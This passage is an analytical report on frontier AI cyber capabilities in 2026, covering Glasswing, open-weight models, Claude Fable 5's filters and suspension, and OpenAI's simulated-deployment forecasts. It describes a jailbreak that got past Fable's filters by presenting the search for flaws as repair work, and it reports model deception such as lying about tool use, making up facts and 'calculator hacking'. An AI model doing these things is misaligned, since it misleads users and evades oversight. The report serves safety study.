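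Other partners have given less precise accounts. Palo Alto Networks said the best models had given it a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit, which helped the company decide which minor bugs to fix. In September, Anthropic said Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. After a flaw is found, someone still has to confirm it, write a fix, and get users to install it. AI had sped up confirming flaws more obviously than getting fixes installed.

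### How long the head start lasted

The head start began on 7 April, or several weeks earlier for some partners. It ends when attackers can get a comparable model without safeguards, most likely one with open weights.

Epoch AI measured this gap on 16 October with its index of hacking ability (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), scored 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had scored 162 and 165 in April. Anyone could therefore download a model about as good at hacking as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Barry presents the same finding in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A few of the scores are based on only a handful of tests.

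Because Epoch AI counted back from October, its figure is not quite the length of the head start. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed the weights for two weeks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. The dates of the open-weight releases give a more direct estimate:

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Time since 7 April | Hacking ability |
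|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Similar to Claude models from before Mythos Preview |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 | Just under 5 months | Slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | About 7 months | Similar to Mythos 5 in AISI's tests |

The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is a little stronger than Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model had probably caught up with Mythos Preview by November. The restriction therefore gave defenders between five and seven months, compared with four to seven months from OpenAI's much-criticised delay in releasing GPT-2.

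Whether the head start ended in August or November depends on how one judges GLM-5.3. Axios reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, above Mythos Preview's 83.1%, but Epoch AI thinks that benchmark can barely distinguish between strong models any more. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and accuses it of copying Anthropic's models. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed ones. GLM-5.3 seems to be close to Mythos Preview at building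 single exploits, but further behind at carrying out long attacks.

Sources agree more about its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Even earlier, in June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the previous version was to jailbreak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

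Access gating can do little for open weights, as Z.ai's two-week delay shows. During the delay, the company gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The gap may be shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December, AISI judged that the gap had stayed about the same since July. Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

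### What defenders can do in that time

If a partner found a flaw in April and fixed it in May, the fix had at least three months to reach users before GLM-5.3 appeared, but the fix for a flaw found in July had only a few weeks. Users are slow to update, which is why Mozilla normally keeps the details of security bugs private for several months after shipping a fix. So the useful head start is shorter than five months for software that people update by hand, such as the systems in many hospitals and factories.

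Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before it reaches users, and attackers can read the fix to learn what was wrong. The time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines is called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. The model had up to 48 hours for each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and was given only information that was public at the time. It succeeded against all six, for about $1,000 each. Visiting the attacker's page would have been enough for a user to have a file stolen.

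Someone with $1,000 could not necessarily have done the same. The team spent more than $100,000 in total, including on building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about the same amount of spending. But no provider's safeguards stopped the work at any point.

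A head start in finding flaws helps defenders only if the fixes reach users before attackers can work out from them how to exploit the flaws. In the study, the fastest attack on Firefox took 12 hours. Both browsers now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, which is harder for volunteers who develop their software in public.

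On the other hand, the head start continued after August. By October, the best closed models had reached 171 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 160 for GLM-5.3. As long as the gap lasts, defenders can search their software with a better model than attackers can download. They can find many flaws, including those in software written since April, before attackers find them with their next model.

Defenders were already under strain that month. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" and reports that emergency responders were overstretched. Lambert sees this partly as the system working, with more people and money going into repairs. Disclosures can result from defenders' searches as well as from attacks, so their number does not show which side was ahead.

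### Objections to choosing the users

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". This understates its membership, but the launch partners were among the richest companies in the world, and some of them sell security products in competition with small firms that had no access. Anthropic replies that these companies' systems make up a very large share of what attackers can target, so fixing them protects the most people. It also donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source security. That is little next to the $100 million in credits, and volunteer maintainers may need people to check and fix reported flaws more than they need a model to find them.

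The launch partners were also all American, and Anthropic's announcement called for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. People in other countries benefit when the Linux Foundation or Apple repairs software that the whole world uses. They benefit much less if their government or hospitals run locally made software, because none of the launch partners had a reason to examine it. Extending access to verified applicants could correct this, depending on which countries' applicants Anthropic accepts.

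Researchers without access could not check Anthropic's claims. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" for that reason. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's analysis have since answered much of this complaint. They supported Anthropic's claims about exploits but left its claim about finding flaws in doubt. These mixed results are a reason to give independent testers access early.

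Restricting release to vetted users may also have a commercial motive, as critics suspected of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2. In *a year to fix security*, jyn credits Glasswing and Daybreak with a lot of good work but notes that both became products once the initial funding ran out. Anthropic did not hide its plan to charge, since it announced its prices on the first day. Restricting access also meant giving up sales to everyone else, at least for a while. Neither fact rules out a commercial motive, but the repairs to Firefox are valuable whatever the motive.

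A more fundamental objection is that such abilities will spread anyway. The Five Eyes security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in 2026 that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concludes from this that nobody can now confine the technology to well-meaning users. A similar argument in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on making systems more secure.

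The spread of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro largely bears out the prediction. But Anthropic had predicted the same thing in April, and it restricted Mythos Preview to gain time for repairs, not to keep the ability secret for good. Glasswing's partners were using that time to make systems more secure. The objection is stronger against anyone who treats vetting as a lasting solution, because vetted users lose their advantage once attackers can download an equally good model, unless the developer has a better one to offer by then.

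## Claude Fable 5: a public release, a jailbreak and a suspension

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it judged its safeguards strong enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later, after researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of those safeguards, the American government imposed export controls and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. It brought Fable back on 1 July with a stricter filter. By September Anthropic had found no malicious hacking on Fable, so the dispute was about potential misuse.

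### One model sold in two forms

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with a new set of filters, and gave the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing Mythos 5, which did not have the filters on hacking. By then Glasswing had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

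Fable's filters are classifiers that look for signs of distillation and for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user. In early data this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Rerouting makes false positives much less annoying, because a wrongly flagged programmer still gets an answer from a good model. But a misuser gets an answer too, so rerouting is only as safe as Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Opus 4.8 cannot reason well enough to complete the riskiest requests. People had already used weaker Claude models to break into companies, though, so rerouting mainly limits the additional harm Fable could do.

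The biology filter was the broadest. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons, and was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill useful in gene therapy. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and admitted that it had accepted overly broad filters to release Fable sooner.

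Anthropic also began to keep all conversations with its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's service. The records help it catch decomposition attacks, though keeping them has some commercial cost. Anthropic promised not to train on the records, to log each time staff look at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases.

### Tests before the launch

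In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. The American government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to break them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, with no attempt to evade the filters | Fable made no progress |
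| A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours |
| Red-teaming by outside organisations on long tasks for agents | No universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test |
| Single harmful requests about hacking, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks | Fable complied with none |
| An automated attacker with 400 turns to complete a short, mostly simple task | Fable resisted better than earlier public models |

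A thousand hours is a lot of work for a team of specialists, but 10,000 users of a popular product would match it if each spent six minutes trying to get round the filters. AISI's result is the most informative in the table because the institute made progress in a short time against the failure that Anthropic most wanted to rule out.

Most of this effort went into finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones. It also wrote at launch that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch the people using them before they did much damage.

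### The safety margin and its cost to honest users

A developer has to decide how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. Fable's classifiers block computer security requests that are plainly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which defenders do every day. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". Because of this margin, a person who gets slightly past the classifiers gets help only with probably harmless requests, not dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

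Nearly all the cost falls on honest users, because there are so many more of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, and that the classifiers catch every harmful session but also flag 5% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 sessions they would flag the one harmful session and about 500 harmless ones. The share of flagged sessions that are really harmful would be:

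$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.9999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.002$$

About 0.2% of flagged accounts would belong to misusers, so a flag would be very weak evidence against the person who triggered it. A company that closed every flagged account would ban about 500 innocent customers for each misuser.

Widening the margin further brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose the classifiers catch 90% of harmful sessions when they flag 5% of harmless ones, and 95% when they flag 10%. In a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, the wider margin would catch five more harmful sessions but inconvenience users in about 50,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each additional harmful session caught. That could be worthwhile if each of the five would have led to a hospital shutdown, but not if they would have found only flaws that any other model could find. Anthropic has not published the figures outsiders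 would need to do this calculation for Fable.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's filters soon after the launch and promptly told Anthropic. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model.

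Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes what the researchers did. They asked Fable to look for security problems in open-source programs with known flaws and in new programs where they had planted flaws. Fable refused, but it complied when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the repairs.

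A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same answers to learn where a program is weak. Moussouris still considers finding and repairing flaws the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and argues that no filter could block this without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Moussouris has campaigned against the export controls but is not taking money from Anthropic, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026).

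Anthropic's account changed slightly. On 12 June it said that the technique had been used to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is closer to an attack. By then Anthropic had given the same work to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the technique gave an attacker practically no extra help, because the attacker could have used another model without tricking it.

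### The order of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They suggested that he tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Herrera and Nolan add that Jassy was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five more companies contacted officials about Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

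At about 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos 5. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone, including the defenders using Mythos 5 to look for flaws. Its other models stayed available.

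Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that before this order, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three earlier opinions, it had said that using software over the internet without receiving a copy is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

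### Why the government acted

Officials and people close to them gave several explanations. The letter itself cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

In a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said that the jailbreak broke down the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A person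 close to Anthropic replied that the first call had contained no details and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Another official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

There was also a dispute about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic removed a telecommunications company at the government's request. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. The Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Semafor's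 *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about the jailbreak.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, spoke more fully on the record than any other official. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the same department, and that other agencies had not reviewed the order.

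That testimony suggests that the jailbreak was not the only reason for the decision. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had permission to do what Fable's filters prevented. Worries about foreign access explain the inclusion of Mythos 5 much better. The jailbreak probably determined when the order came, but distrust over Mythos had been building for weeks.

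*The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the commentator thezvi, concludes that there was no jailbreak but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable down. A short voluntary pause would have lost the company some sales and goodwill, while a leak of Mythos's abilities could have done lasting damage, and officials had little time to find out whether there was one. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic argued that withdrawing products because of narrow jailbreaks, if made a general rule, would stop every company from releasing new models.

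### The return and what the new filter cost

On 26 June the government let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters.

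Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is too vague to help an attacker. It admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returned Fable solved 54.8% of the tasks on a software engineering test at the first attempt, about 10 percentage points less than in June. Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%, so Fable's lead over the older model had shrunk by about half. Fable's scores on professional work outside programming hardly changed, which fits Mercor's view that the new classifier caused the drop.

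In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the filters hurt defenders more than attackers. Most organisations that need help with security will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they have to use Fable, which now hands more of their work to a weaker model. Attackers can switch to models without such filters. Her argument is strong for this technique if weaker models could do the same job, but it is less convincing for the filters as a whole, because they also cover long attacks in which Mythos-class models are much better than the alternatives.

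The new classifier is therefore hard to justify by the uplift it prevents. Anthropic itself called the blocked behaviour routine defensive work. The main benefit was that Fable could return, while the burden fell on programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

### Voluntary testing under the June executive order

Ten days before the controls, President Trump had signed a gentler executive order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to set up a voluntary scheme within 60 days. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that this part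 does not authorise compulsory licensing for the release of AI models.

The Commerce Department avoided that limit by using older export-law powers, which the order left intact. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take the voluntary route. Few companies would treat the scheme as optional after hearing that, and one person described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". On 26 June OpenAI said it had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

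When Fable returned, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff help and computing power for the tests. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Such testing could have helped only to a limited extent in June, because Anthropic had already worked with the government on Fable before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release.

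Members of Congress from both parties questioned the episode. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, described the order as a significant new use of export law. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

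Officials and Anthropic were using the word "jailbreak" for very different dangers. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score each jailbreak on four criteria, and is drafting the details with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has not published scores for the Amazon technique, so the last column applies the four criteria to the facts above.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon technique |
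|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes even experts well beyond what existing tools offer | Very low, if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | It works for many different offensive tasks | Low to middling: it worked on various programs, but mostly for finding flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works at the first or second try, with little skill | Middling: the request was simple, but the later steps took manual work |
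| Discoverability | Anyone can find or look up the method | High: it used ordinary language, and the press soon described it |

Some of the scores suggest a serious jailbreak and others a minor one, so the overall rating depends heavily on how they are combined. It would make more sense to multiply the scores, or to use capability gain as an upper limit on the total, than to average them, because a method that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities is harmless however easy it is to find. A simple average would misleadingly rate this jailbreak as moderate.

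The scale also would not have settled the argument in June. Officials believed the technique unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, which would have meant a very high score for capability gain, while Anthropic believed it unlocked almost none of them. Deciding who was right required running the same tasks on other models, which takes days rather than 90 minutes. With the scale, both sides would at least have known which test to run. The scale is more useful if an independent body such as CAISI does the scoring, since a developer has an interest in finding that its own model's jailbreaks are minor.

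For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that people are already using to devastate power grids or banks. That is very late to act, and the published outline gives no response time for a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has used yet.

### Whether Anthropic should have seen it coming

Anthropic said on launch day that it expected people to find jailbreaks. It planned for them with the safety margin, the rerouting and the 30-day records. The design worked as intended in this respect, because the technique got into the safety margin but not past it.

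Anthropic was less successful at foreseeing the method. Presenting a search for flaws as repair work is one of the first things a tester might try, since the two jobs overlap so much. Amazon's researchers found the gap within about two days of the launch. Amazon was a founding member of Glasswing and had been working with Mythos Preview since April. If Anthropic had given Fable to such partners a couple of weeks before releasing it to everyone, as Google later did with Gemini 4 Argon, they might well have reported the problem while it was still easy to discuss calmly. A staged release would have been much less disruptive than a suspension of nearly three weeks.

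The government's reaction was harder to predict. No American government had used export controls in this way, the executive order had just disclaimed compulsory licensing, and Axios reports that officials had raised no objection to the release date. But there were warning signs. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and officials were unhappy about the growth of Glasswing. Fox Business reports that the government had told Anthropic to expect Fable to be the first test of the new order.

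Anthropic had also raised expectations by saying in April that it would release such a model once it had safeguards strong enough "to reliably prevent misuse". In June it said that it now had them and that some jailbreaks were inevitable. A security specialist sees no contradiction, because a safeguard can reliably prevent serious misuse and still let through minor things. But an official who had spent two months hearing how dangerous Mythos was could easily take the first reported jailbreak to mean that the safeguards had failed.

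Anthropic had prepared for the technical side of a jailbreak, but it had no agreed way to show outsiders that the jailbreak was minor, and no way to restrict the model without switching it off for everyone. The problem was mostly these gaps rather than a failure to foresee misuse. A company that expects its safeguards to fail sometimes can fill such gaps in advance, even if it cannot predict who will react or how.

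### The filters from July to November

Anthropic had described Fable's broad biology filter as temporary. Moussouris mentions an absurd case in which bee flatulence set off the filter for biological weapons. Anthropic later announced a revision in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. At launch it had also planned to give a small number of vetted researchers a version of Fable without the biology and chemistry filters, but with the hacking filters still on. Vetting lets a company keep the public filter cautious without blocking the scientists it most wants to help, but it doesn't help students or amateurs with innocent questions.

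In an essay on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches.

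At the same time, Amodei announced that Anthropic will start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Johnson's article treats the six weeks as the length of the release pause, but the sentence it quotes from Amodei gives no end date for that pause, which depends on the classifiers. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that current models, including Fable, remain available.

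The decision cost Anthropic some sales, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Nolan also reports that the decision came as people concerned with AI safety were increasingly critical of Anthropic.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws requiring developers to assess risks and submit to outside testing. Amodei would also let the government block deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. This is consistent with Anthropic's position in June, when it accepted that governments should be able to stop unsafe releases but objected to the lack of a clear and fair process.

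Amodei did not say how the classifiers had fallen short. They may have missed too many attacks, or caught enough only by blocking too many honest users. In June Anthropic responded to its doubts by widening the safety margin and releasing the model anyway. A wider margin hurts users more as models improve, because each false positive sends the user back to a model that is further behind the new one.

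## An experiment in prediction: OpenAI's simulated deployments

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested whether determined attackers could get past its filters, but such tests do not show how often a model will give forbidden answers in everyday use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast that rate for OpenAI's models, then compared their forecasts with what happened. Most forecasts were roughly the right size. But they covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which contain very little of the rare and serious misuse that developers fear most.

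### How the simulation works

Suppose a ChatGPT user exchanges a few messages with the old model, GPT-5.2, and then asks for help threatening a neighbour. The researchers keep the conversation through that request and have the unreleased GPT-5.4 write a reply in place of GPT-5.2's. They do the same for a large random sample of recent conversations, after software has removed identifying details. Another model then grades each new answer against written descriptions of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If it flags 40 answers in 100,000 as harassment, the forecast is 40 per 100,000. The researchers freeze the forecast and the grading instructions. After the release, they grade a sample of GPT-5.4's real answers in the same way and compare the two rates.

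The main advantage of using old conversations is that they include attempts at misuse about as often as people made them, so the simulation captures some of the scale that other tests miss. Models also often recognise tests and may behave better as a result, a problem the simulation avoids. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to pick out the tests, it labelled almost all of the traditional ones as tests, but only about 5% of the simulated conversations and 5% of the real ones.

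OpenAI's usual test for forbidden content, Challenging Prompts, also uses real conversations, but only difficult ones in which earlier models answered badly. OpenAI can use the scores to compare a model with an older one, but not to estimate how often users will get a bad answer.

### When OpenAI made the forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 was the starting point, which left three releases to forecast.

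The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. Only the GPT-5.4 forecast was a blind test. They registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new version on 20 April, when the model was already public. They first looked at the real results the next day, so they could not have adjusted the second forecast to fit them. However, the second forecast came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

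This matters because the first version did not do significantly better than Challenging Prompts, or than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The second version beat Challenging Prompts, but its advantage shrank after the researchers corrected a mistake in how they had calculated the rival forecast. They reported the mistake themselves and no longer count the result as a confirmed prediction.

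### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts if a problem will become more or less common. The simulation could be compared with Challenging Prompts in nine categories across the three releases, giving 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

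Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were about extremism. None of the models gave an extremist answer in that test, so it predicted no change, but the real rate moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from the blind forecast. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

Predicting the actual rate is harder. The forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

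Overall, assuming no change from the previous model was about as accurate as the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Successive models often behave alike, so the previous model's rate is a good guess. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This pattern is of limited use to a developer, who does not know before the release which rates will change.

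### Forbidden content and the model's own deception

Eleven of the 20 categories concern forbidden content. The other nine concern the model's conduct, mostly ways of misleading the user, and have little to do with misuse. Even some of the forbidden content, such as answers that encourage a user's delusions, mainly harms the person asking. The table gives rates per 100,000 answers for the seven categories closest to misuse and three about deception.

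| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| *Deception:* lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
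| *Deception:* making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| *Deception:* "calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was closer to the real rate than the old rate was in six of the seven misuse categories, but in only five of the other 13. The method may therefore work better for misuse than its overall results suggest, although seven categories from one release are not much evidence. The forecast was also too low in five of the seven misuse categories. For extremism, the real rate was about 3.5 times the forecast. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make developers less worried than they should be.

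The largest error, 21-fold, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. Without such differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

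One of the retrospective forecasts was wrong about a more serious matter. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.2 would help with violent crime less than half as often as GPT-5.1, but it actually helped about a quarter more often.

All of these figures count bad answers rather than people with bad intentions. They exclude refused requests for help with a crime, and answers that look harmless but serve a harmful plan. The grader checks only the last answer in a conversation, so it would probably have passed most of what Claude wrote for the fake dating apps.

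### Which users and requests the sample leaves out

Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming agent Codex, and the API, through which customers connect their own software to OpenAI's models.

These gaps matter more for misuse than for most other problems. Someone automating spam would normally use an API, and a hacker who wants an agent to run an attack would use a programming tool. The abuse of Grok's image editing depended on photographs, which a sample without attachments does not contain. A cautious criminal can also change the privacy setting. None of the 20 categories is specifically about hacking or biological weapons, the two dangers for which developers have restricted their strongest models.

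The users in the sample also cannot react to the new model. If GPT-5.4 refuses a request, a real user may reword it or try a jailbreak, but the simulation stops after one answer. In early experiments, the researchers found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That is reassuring about ordinary users, but it is little evidence about people who keep trying, because they are too few to affect an average.

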